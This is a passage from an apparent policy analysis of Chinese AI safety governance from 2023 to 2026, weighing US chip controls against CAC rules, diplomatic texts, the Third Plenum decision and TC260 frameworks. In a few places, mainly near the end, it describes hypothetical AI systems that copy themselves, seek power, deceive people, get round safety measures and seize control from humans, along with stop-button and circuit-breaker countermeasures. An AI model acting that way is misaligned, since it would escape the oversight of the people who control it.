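Some of their objections were practical. Lawyers and industry representatives asked how anyone could verify data taken from the open internet or generated by other AI systems. Sun and Zeng pointed out that a business building on an open-source model often can't know what the model was trained on, and so could not make the disclosure the draft required. Seven scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that could sway opinion, and the CAC adopted that limit.

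There was also a broader strategic argument that China did not have to choose between growth and *anquan*, because falling behind was itself the danger. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in party circles. The export controls and ChatGPT both made this argument more persuasive.

The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies co-signed the final rules. The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), records that the CAC's leadership passed the measures on 23 May. That was less than two weeks after the comment period closed and less than four weeks after the Politburo met. The official questions and answers on the rules, the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, give the Politburo's sentence on general AI as the first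 reason for issuing them. That sentence cannot have been a reason for the draft, which was already public when the Politburo met, but it came in time to shape the revision. Its being listed first may not show that it did, since Chinese officials tend to cite the top leader first whatever their actual reasons.

Softening a draft may also be fairly normal. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, a later issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites the 2023 change to the training-data clause and predicts that a new clause on training data will be softened too. If the CAC habitually drafts stricter rules than it expects to adopt, some of the 2023 loosening would have happened without pressure from abroad.

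### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, held on 18 July, five days after the CAC published its softened rules. At the meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used the strongest official Chinese language on loss of control up to that point.

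In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), the ambassador warned that the effects of AI might exceed the limits of human understanding, and that the technology must not become "a runaway wild horse". Zhang said governments should "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and test AI systems throughout their life cycle, so that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang also wanted leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might do serious harm.

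The science ministry's 2021 ethics norms already included a stop button, as CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) shows. Chinese diplomats had previously asked for an off switch for weapons. Zhang extended the idea to AI in general at the UN Security Council, and presented the escape of AI from human control as something governments must prevent. At the same meeting, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went much further, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Zhang thanked Zeng for the briefing but did not repeat the warning.

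Zhang also attacked the United States without naming it, saying that "a certain developed country" was pursuing technological hegemony by building exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing the technology of others.

Foreign advocates of cooperation still cite the speech. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) updated in October 2026, quotes the lines about the wild horse and the stop button but leaves out the attack. MIRI is an American group worried about superintelligence. The speech is weak evidence of China's commitment, since the rules that the CAC had just published did not require any Chinese company to build a stop button or test for loss of control. Zhang also did not choose the occasion, because the Security Council was taking up AI for the first time and its permanent members had to talk about it.

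### Did attention to safety fall?

Judged only by the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), safety requirements for generative AI fell, at least if "safety" covers the accuracy of chatbots. Companies faced lighter duties in August 2023 than the CAC had proposed in April, but that proposal never took effect. They still faced more duties than in October 2022, when China had no rules for generative AI.

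The party's own texts are harder to reconcile with a fall. On 30 May Xi chaired a national security meeting that called for better "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023). A Beijing newspaper's account of the meeting repeated the old formula about keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. Heide, apparently translating the same statement, writes "AI safety governance". The readout's neighbouring phrase is about safeguarding political security, which suggests that the participants were thinking mainly of threats to party rule. But this was the second time in five weeks that a meeting under Xi had raised the risks of AI. The leadership evidently saw no contradiction between raising those risks and adopting the lighter rules, which the CAC's leaders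 had approved a week earlier.

Domestic rules loosened while diplomats talked more about loss of control, and party leaders moved a little in both directions. The Carnegie Endowment's theory that Beijing regulates lightly when it feels technologically weak fits the rules well but explains less of what officials said.

We can't tell from the evidence how much of this the chip controls caused, because the controls, ChatGPT and the slump arrived within months of each other, and each gave officials a reason to help AI companies. The best natural comparison is between April and July 2023, when the Chinese rules changed but American chip policy did not. Washington made no major revision to the controls until October. The consultation and the Politburo meeting took place during those three months, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June, after which the government stopped publishing the figure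 for a while. The revision of the Chinese rules was therefore not a response to any new American move, though it could still have been a delayed response to the 2022 controls.

Even with better dates, it may not be possible to separate the effects of the controls and ChatGPT on the loosening, because the fear of falling behind came from the combination. ChatGPT gave Chinese officials more reason to care about chips for training language models, and the controls made it harder for Chinese companies to catch up by buying more hardware.

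The grievance clause is the exception, because ChatGPT gave Chinese diplomats no reason to accuse anyone of obstruction. Between December 2021 and July 2023, their wording went from barriers, to malicious obstruction, to malicious obstruction by "a certain developed country". The first two versions blamed no one in particular. The spiral model predicts this kind of hardening after American tightening. However, the evidence comes from three texts written for three different meetings, and Zhang made the sharpest accusation in the same speech that asked the world to cooperate on keeping AI under control.

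## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration, autumn 2023

On 18 October 2023, one day after Washington widened the chip controls, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals for how the world should govern AI. Two weeks later, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable systems. The documents offer little evidence that the Initiative was a reaction to the widened controls or that joining the Declaration was a reconciliation, though the Initiative's complaints partly reflect the chip controls.

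### The Initiative's clauses on safety

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023, English text) has three opening paragraphs and eleven recommendations. The fifth recommendation covers both testing and human control. It calls for a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels" (风险等级测试评估体系), with different treatment for different types and grades of system. It also says developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

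China's November 2022 paper on AI ethics already called for human control and tiered management of AI, in nearly the same words as the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative mainly adds testing by risk level, but it does not define the levels or specify who would run the tests and what should happen to a system that fails.

The Initiative is weaker on loss of control than Chinese diplomats' earlier statements. It omits Ambassador Zhang's stop button and the warning about risks beyond human control. It also omits the 2022 paper's advice to bear worst-case scenarios in mind and its caution about using technologies prematurely. Xi gave China's position on AI governance more political weight, but its content on frontier risk became thinner. Perhaps officials tone down vivid language before the top leader puts his name to it.

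The English version also never uses the word "safety". Translators rendered *anquan* as "secure" or "security" every time, even in 社会安全, the safety of society, which became "social security", a term that in English usually refers to pensions and welfare benefits.

The Global AI Governance Initiative treats security as partly political. Its second recommendation calls on AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems". The Chinese version opposes using 人工智能技术优势, an advantage in AI technology, for these purposes, which directs the objection at whichever country is ahead. The English version leaves out the word for "advantage".

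The last recommendation calls for developing countries to have more say in AI governance and for richer states to help them close the gap in AI. It also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international institution to govern AI. This goes a little further than Xi's remarks to the BRICS group of emerging economies that August. One version of those remarks, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), refers only to an "international mechanism with wide participation". Still, supporting discussions commits China to little, and the Initiative gives the institution no powers.

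### The grievance clauses

In its fourth recommendation, the Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It then opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that create barriers and disrupt the global AI supply chain. Placing these objections straight after the statement on equal rights presents China's dispute with Washington over chips as a matter of principle for every country.

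The Chinese text is harsher than the English. It uses 恶意 ("maliciously") twice, in 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 (maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development) and 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 (maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain). The English omits the word both times and softens "cutting off" to "disrupting". Translators had kept "malicious obstruction" in the 2022 paper, so an English equivalent was available. If Chinese officials put grievances in texts mainly for foreign readers, the English should be the harsher version.

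The table sets the Initiative beside the three earlier texts.

| Text | What China objects to | Whom it blames |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese central government, December 2021, on military AI | Ideological lines; overstretching national security; man-made barriers in science and technology | Nobody in particular |
| Chinese central government, November 2022, on AI ethics | Exclusive groups; malicious obstruction of others' technology | Nobody in particular |
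| Zhang, July 2023, at the Security Council | Exclusive clubs; malicious obstruction; artificial barriers; decoupling; technological hegemony | "A certain developed country" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, October 2023, the Initiative | Ideological lines; exclusive groups; obstruction of others' AI; monopolies; unilateral coercive measures; cutting off the AI supply chain | Nobody in particular |

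The supply-chain clause is new and almost certainly refers to the chip controls. The October text is therefore more specific than the July one about the method it objects to, but it drops the accusation against "a certain developed country". This interrupts the steady hardening of the previous two years.

The charge of malice may have come from the dispute over chips. According to Jeong, in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls and of acting "maliciously" on 8 October 2022, the day after the first controls. Less than six weeks later, the paper on AI ethics objected to "malicious obstruction", whereas the 2021 paper had used the word only about the misuse of weapons. This evidence is only suggestive, because spokespeople may well have used the word in older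 disputes.

### The sequence of dates

All times below are Beijing time.

- **Before 2 October.** American officials told Chinese counterparts to expect an update to the chip rules around the first anniversary of the originals, as Freifeld and Alper (2023), in *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month*, reported.
- **5 October.** A government posting showed that an updated rule on chipmaking equipment was in final review, according to Fox News' *US poised to tighten restrictions on chip equipment exports to China* (2023).
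- **16 October.** Mao Ning told Washington to stop "destabilizing global industrial and supply chains", a remark in Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*.
- **17 October, evening.** The Commerce Department released the new rules. Boak (2023), in *Biden’s chip war against China is ramping up*, had the news out by 21:30, which was 9:30 in the morning in Washington. Only the additions to the Entity List, 13 organisations in all, took effect that day, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted.
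- **18 October, morning.** Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. Highlights of the speech were online by 10:22, in China Daily's *Xi: China to take eight steps to support high-quality B&R cooperation* (2023).
- **18 October, 13:52.** The foreign ministry posted a summary of the Initiative. The CAC's link to the full text, in Chinese and English, carries the same date.
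- **18 October, evening.** The commerce ministry said that China "strongly deplores" the new rules, in a statement carried by China Daily's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023).
- **23 October.** China's UN ambassador sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows.
- **1 November.** Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain issued the Bletchley Declaration.
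- **16 November.** The new chip rules took effect.

Chinese officials surely could not have written the Initiative in the roughly thirteen hours between the news of the rules and the highlights of Xi's speech. They had to agree on eleven recommendations, translate them and get a mention into a speech by the head of state. Much of the wording also already existed. In August, Xi (2023), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, had asked BRICS countries to fend off risks together and make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". The Initiative has almost the same sentence. In Chinese it opens with 我们重申, "we reaffirm", which openly acknowledges the repetition. The English version has "we call on", which hides it.

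In his forum speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, Xi (2023) opposed "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling and supply chain disruption", most of which he had already objected to in August. Two sentences of the speech, in the fifth of its eight steps, were about AI.

Someone could still have added the supply-chain clause overnight, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary the next day makes this less likely. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which lists the Initiative's "core components", keeps the objection to exclusive groups but leaves out monopolies, coercive measures and supply chains. It would be odd to drop a retort written only hours earlier. However, the remarks also leave out the human control clause, so the ministry may just have been trying to fit eleven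 recommendations into a paragraph.

The export controls may still have influenced the Initiative. Beijing knew weeks ahead that an update to the controls was coming, so the drafters could have written a response before it was announced. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the order of the two announcements. Early drafts of the Initiative would settle the matter, but nobody outside the Chinese government has them.

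The announcements fell close together because of two unrelated anniversaries. The forum marked ten years of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. American officials wanted to publish near the first anniversary of the original controls but had not finished the technical work at the end of September. They also wanted to avoid publishing shortly before a November summit in San Francisco that they hoped Xi would attend.

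Beijing reacted to the new rules within a day through its commerce ministry, which vowed to take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests, according to Fortune's *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023). Policy responses take longer. *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that China's overall response in the first few months after October 2022 looked far smaller than the US action, partly because major policies take time to develop. A one-day interval is therefore the wrong basis for judging whether a text like the Initiative is a reaction.

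Over a longer interval, the content of the grievance clauses did change somewhat in response to US policy. By October 2023, after a year of chip controls, Chinese diplomats were objecting in terms that fit chips better than anything else. The spiral model predicts this change, but not that they would stop singling out one country just as the controls were tightening again. The setting explains that better. Zhang was speaking at the Security Council, with American diplomats in the room. Xi was hosting the UN Secretary-General and guests from more than 20 countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2023), while the Chinese and US governments were trying to repair relations.

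Complaints also reappear in later official texts. The Chinese government resubmitted the Initiative to a UN panel on science and technology in *Contribution by China* (2025), dated November 2025. By then, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China. A complaint in a later Chinese text may therefore be left over from 2023, which makes it poor evidence of Beijing's attitude when the text was published.

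### What China agreed to at Bletchley

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China among the countries "represented", and the government's press release refers to countries "endorsing" the text. The declaration was not a treaty, although people usually say that China "signed" it.

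The governments agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might not do what people want. This language addresses frontier risk much more directly than anything in the Initiative.

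The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration committed themselves to very little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, support a network of research on frontier AI safety and meet again in 2024. They set no limits on models and required no tests. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. Phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify many of the promises, and governments could take different approaches according to "national circumstances".

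That last provision suited Beijing because it resembled the Initiative's call for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". China did not get a UN institution, an endorsement of open-source AI or any mention of supply chains. It accepted the declaration two weeks after the US widened its chip controls, although the text did not object to them.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at the summit. At the opening session, he repeated the Initiative's position that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. China took no part in the smaller session the next day, where a group of mostly Western governments discussed testing new models with the companies that make them. Britain had chosen which governments attended, so China's absence does not show that it refused to discuss testing.

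### How the West read China's signature

In Britain, the argument was mostly about whether China should have been invited to the summit. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak thought any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. In a statement to Parliament after the summit, the government called the declaration a "landmark".

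One supporter of AI safety, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, welcomed the number and importance of the countries involved but hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

Truss's objection and Sunak's defence are both compatible with what happened, because a government can use AI to control its citizens and also fear losing control of AI. Beijing gave up nothing by signing, and a government with no interest in safety could have signed just as easily, so the signature can't show whether China had that fear. China also had a selfish reason to sign, since in 2023 the extra responsibility for frontier models fell mainly on American companies.

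China's signature is more useful as evidence about its conduct. If tighter American controls made China refuse to discuss AI risk, it would likely have stayed away from the summit in early November 2023, but it attended. This is only weak evidence against the crudest version of the spiral model, because Britain was the host and staying away would not have punished the United States. Nor does China's attendance support the deterrence model, since nothing suggests that Wu went because of the new chip rules.

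Chinese officials continued to promote the Initiative. On 11 November the ambassador in London set out China's vision of AI governance in The Times, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs notice *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). At home, TC260 held a week of meetings on standards from 1 to 4 November. Gao Lin, who ran the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed there that the Initiative serve as a guiding framework for new standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Language from a diplomatic document could reach Chinese engineers in this way, and the Initiative's complaint about supply chains did appear in TC260's safety frameworks from 2024.

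## The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

By mid-2024 the highest-ranking Chinese text on keeping AI under human control was still Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which was written for foreigners. In July the party's Central Committee issued a very long decision, addressed to its own officials, that called for a system to supervise the *anquan* of AI. Foreign analysts have put a great deal of weight on this phrase, which is only twelve characters long.

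### Why a plenum decision binds ministries

A party congress elects the Central Committee every five years, and the full committee meets once or twice a year. By custom, the third of these meetings, the Third Plenum, sets economic and social policy. According to OSW (2024), a Polish research centre, the Third Plenum of 1978 began "reform and opening-up", and the one in 1993 adopted the principles of a socialist market economy. The 2013 meeting promised markets a "decisive role", which raised hopes of liberalisation. *Xi Jinping sticks to his guns*, from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy (2024), counts only the 1978 plenum as truly transformational, so a promise made at one of these meetings may not change much.

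The 2024 plenum met in Beijing from 15 to 18 July. The official communiqué records that 199 full members and 165 alternates attended, and that Xi explained the draft decision to them. The plenum adopted the decision on the last day, and the party published it on 21 July, according to Xinhua's *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). It contains sixty articles and more than 300 reform measures for roughly the next five years.

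Ministries can't ignore the decision's reforms because of two of its articles. In the official English translation, Article 57 makes party committees at all levels responsible for carrying out the Central Committee's decisions. Article 60 requires departments to set tasks and timelines and name a body responsible for each reform, and it provides for inspections. The Global AI Governance Initiative has no such provisions, so officials can neglect it at much less risk to their careers.

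In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng (2024) called the decision's line on AI one of the strongest public signals so far that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety.

### The clause and its neighbours

The line on AI safety is at the end of Article 51, in the part on national security. The Chinese, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2024), is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A more literal one would be "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

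Article 51 is about public safety (公共安全, "public security" in the official translation). It covers major emergencies and disaster relief first, then workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity and AI. The decision deals with chatbots in a separate part on culture.

| | Article 40 | Article 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 |
| Official English | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
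| Part of the decision | Culture | National security |
| Subject of the article | Governing cyberspace | Public safety |
| Neighbouring items | Online public opinion, protecting minors online | Disasters, accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity |

This separation is the best evidence that censorship was not the main purpose of Article 51, because Article 40 would have been enough for that.

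The decision's verbs also suggest that the drafters did not regard the CAC's rules as the system they wanted. Article 40 calls for "improving" (完善) the CAC's existing regime for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Article 51 uses "establish" (建立) for AI, but verbs meaning to improve or strengthen for every other item.

It is less clear how strongly the surrounding topics suggest that the AI clause refers to catastrophic risks. In the Chinese text, the AI clause shares a sentence with the cybersecurity clause, while biosafety and disasters are covered in separate sentences. A reader at the Cyberspace Administration of China could reasonably take the shared sentence to be about hacked models and stolen data.

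The official English translation doesn't settle this either, because the officials who carry out the decision work from the Chinese, which has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted in its review of 2024 that the official translators chose "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had "security". The translators seem to have considered the difference, since in the same article of the decision they translated the biological *anquan* as "biosafety and biosecurity".

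### What the study guide told officials

After a plenum, the party publishes books to explain the decision to its members. One of them, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, comes from two publishing houses, one under the party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department. Interpret: China, a project of the think tank CSIS, has translated part of the book. Question 97 is why China needs a system for supervising AI *anquan*, and the answer gives three reasons.

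The first is the speed of AI development. The compilers list possible harms to employment, law and ethics, privacy and the norms of international relations, and want regulators to act before the harm occurs. The second is economic. The compilers say officials should learn from past cases of "development first, governance later", assess the "unpredictable" risks of a disruptive technology, and give up growth that sacrifices safety. The third is China's wish to lead in global AI governance.

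The answer does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or any other specific catastrophe. It repeats Xi's old formula about AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" without adding to it. "Unpredictable" risks could include frontier AI risks, but readers would have to infer that.

The guide's sentence on growth became well known abroad in a more dramatic translation. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) quoted it as a call for China to "abandon uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety. The Chinese phrase is 粗放增长, a stock term in Chinese economics, familiar to officials, for growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital instead of using them better. Interpret: China translates it more accurately as "extensive growth". The sentence is still about AI, since it is part of the guide's answer on AI and begins with using AI to promote development.

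It is also unclear how much of this is Xi's own view. The Economist reported that Xi was said to have edited the guide personally, and Ng names Xi and other members of the Politburo's Standing Committee as co-editors. The *100 Questions* contains the passages that The Economist and Ng describe, but Interpret: China credits it only to teams at the two publishers. Even if Xi is named as an editor, that would be weak evidence that he wrote the answer to question 97.

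An op-ed in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, went further. According to Matt Sheehan, it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. This is much closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety, but an op-ed has less authority than a study guide and far less than the decision.

### Sheehan's case that elite views were changing

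Sheehan (2024) made the fullest argument that the clause reflected a real shift. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published five weeks after the decision, argued that concern about catastrophic risk had started among China's leading scientists and was now gaining some traction at the top of the party.

There is strong evidence that leading Chinese scientists took catastrophic AI risk seriously before the plenum. Gao Wen, who runs a major laboratory and briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that an artificial general intelligence able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, began raising safety in talks around 2020 and did so more urgently in 2023. That October, Yao and Xue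 Lan, who chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a paper with Western scientists that named human extinction as a possible outcome. In March 2024, Yao and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed a statement on red lines for AI developers.

Sheehan connected the scientists to the leaders by arguing that academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. Chinese academics sit on advisory bodies, and officials consult them on new rules. Sheehan traced the language upwards from the science ministry's ethics norms of 2021 to Xi's Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and finally the plenum. Sheehan was confident that the plenum's clause did not refer to the content chatbots produce, and read its placement in the decision as evidence of concern about large-scale threats to the public,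 comparable to disasters or epidemics.

The evidence for this second half of the argument is more circumstantial. In June 2024 Xi wrote to Yao to congratulate him on twenty years of work in China. The Economist treats the letter as a clue to Xi's thinking, but congratulating Yao does not amount to endorsing his warnings. When Colville asked that September what the party's leaders understand about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know".

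Sheehan doesn't use one small piece of supporting evidence from state media. On 17 July, while the plenum was in session, Xinhua published an article about AI agents deceiving people, getting round safety measures and escaping control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that the article cited the paper Yao and Xue had signed. So the party's main news agency was at least willing to publish the idea that week.

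Sheehan had considerable reservations. He thought the leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety, and expected work on catching up and on safety to grow together. Chinese AI companies had published relatively little safety research. The scientists also disagreed. Gao told a Shanghai conference that July that general AI was a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. The plenum documents did not make clear which risks the party meant or what it would do about them.

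### How much one clause can bear

AI safety gets only half a sentence in the decision's sixty articles. That is weak evidence of low priority, because almost everything in a plenum decision gets half a sentence. Food and drug safety gets no more, and nobody concludes from this that the party is indifferent to it.

A stronger objection is that the instruction is vague. The Central Committee did not name an agency to run the system, the types of AI model it should cover or the tests a model should pass, and it set no date for this reform in particular. Article 60 leaves such matters to the departments. Several of them were already competing to lead on AI, and the vague wording let each claim that its existing work fulfilled the instruction.

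The CAC may have done that. On 12 August its director, Zhuang Rongwen, gave Xinhua an interview about what the decision meant for cyberspace. According to Concordia AI's summary, Zhuang promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, which sounds like Article 51. But the harms he listed were leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations, so he may have had Article 40 in mind. Zhuang, who heads the country's most powerful AI regulator, apparently did not mention frontier risk.

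Chinese entrepreneurs told Sheehan that summer that the CAC tested their models constantly and changed its mind from week to week about what content was unacceptable. China therefore already had a working system for supervising AI, though it was built for a different purpose. Ng pointed out that regulators could adapt it, but in October 2024 this was still only a possibility. Companies already had to assess their own models before registering them, and officials could add a question about help with biological weapons.

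### What followed by 2026

Some measures soon followed the decision. On 3 September 2024, Beijing's city government set up an institute for AI safety and governance under Zeng Yi, the scientist who had warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI. Six days later, the standards committee TC260 published a safety framework that mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable. Shanghai had created a similar laboratory on 8 July, a week before the plenum opened, though it is sometimes grouped with these measures.

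The sign Sheehan had most wanted to see was a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Something close to it appeared in early 2025, when leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at a summit in France, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The association brought existing organisations together rather than creating a new regulator.

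Scholars were still debating what the system should be. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the government should lead, with help from markets and communities. They also treated the clause as partly a growth policy, presenting supervision as a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new economic growth.

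No general AI law followed, although later laws and plans did address AI safety. In January 2026, eighteen months after the party ordered a new system for AI safety, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, described AI safety defences as still exploratory and older management methods as a poor fit. The decision's five-year horizon gives officials until about 2029, so it is too early to conclude that the order will not be carried out.

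### The decision and the chip controls

Washington had widened the October 2022 export controls in 2023 and had not yet loosened them when the plenum met. Chinese leaders gave AI safety its highest-ranking mention to date after nearly two years of American tightening. The simple spiral model predicts less safety language in these conditions.

The tightening did not necessarily produce the clause. The release of ChatGPT and the scientists' concerns explain it at least as well, and Gao and Yao had raised theirs before the controls of October 2022. Article 51 also expresses no grievance. The party responded to American pressure elsewhere, including in Article 53, which calls for stronger mechanisms against foreign sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction". Other readers of the decision thought this response was its real subject. OSW judged in *The economy according to Xi Jinping* that preparing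 for confrontation with the United States remained the party's unwavering priority, and MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, thought the country was building the capacity to go it alone.

The study guide links AI safety to US technology controls. Its answer on supply chains accuses the United States and other Western countries of "containment and suppression", and lists integrated circuits first among the products China must be able to control for itself. Its answer on AI safety ends by opposing 小院高墙 in AI. The phrase means "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's term for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Interpret: China translates it as "walled gardens", which obscures the reference to US policy.

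A book for party members included a complaint about American technology controls in its explanation of why China should supervise AI. Chinese officials would have had little reason to put the complaint there if they made such complaints only to win over foreign governments. The explanation also cites American AI safety standards, without criticism, as evidence that other countries take the problem seriously.

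## The three TC260 safety frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Seven weeks after the party published the plenum decision, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released its first AI Safety Governance Framework. It issued version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 a year after that. The frameworks are the most comparable series of Chinese texts on AI safety, because the same committee has covered the same subject in the same kind of document every year. Most other Chinese texts on AI safety come from different bodies writing for different occasions, so a change between two of them may only reflect a change of author.

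All three frameworks came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026. Because the calendar is fixed, only their contents might show how Beijing responds to Washington, whose chip policy was different each time. By September 2024 Washington had only tightened its controls. By September 2025 it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, and by September 2026 it had agreed to sales of the much stronger H200.

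### Who drafts the frameworks and what force they have

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), but outside organizations also helped draft Framework 2.0, including some of the companies it would restrain. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that its acknowledgements include the country's most influential government-adjacent technical bodies, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

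The lead drafter has also changed, which makes the three editions a little less comparable. The national computer emergency response centre organised the work on 2.0, according to the CAC notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For 3.0, the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) instead names two bodies close to the CAC, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre.

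None of the editions is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

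There is some evidence for this. In January 2025, four months after releasing 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI noted that standards plans from this period covered frontier risks. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies this as a national standard for classifying AI applications. However, the standards that Sheehan and Singer report as already in force cover labelling AI-generated content, which has little to do with frontier risk.

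TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives its purpose as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. It does not mention the plenum, so its text does not support treating it as the first product of the plenum's order for an AI safety system.

### Loss of control, from a future risk to reported behaviour

Framework 1.0 covers loss of control in one sentence, at the end of a list of ethical risks. Under a heading about AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", it describes hypothetical systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

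A table at the back of TC260's document pairs every risk with countermeasures. For uncontrollable AI, the technical countermeasure is emergency management for systems used in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. This would do little against a system that was copying itself between data centres. Under the guidelines, users in those sectors should keep AI under human control, but developers are only expected to use "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" that keep ethical and similar risks manageable.

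Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. It also added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which starts by requiring that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer report that the suggested countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Version 2.0 still treated loss of control as hypothetical. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage in which the drafters write that sudden leaps in intelligence "cannot be excluded", and that AI might then compete with humanity for control.

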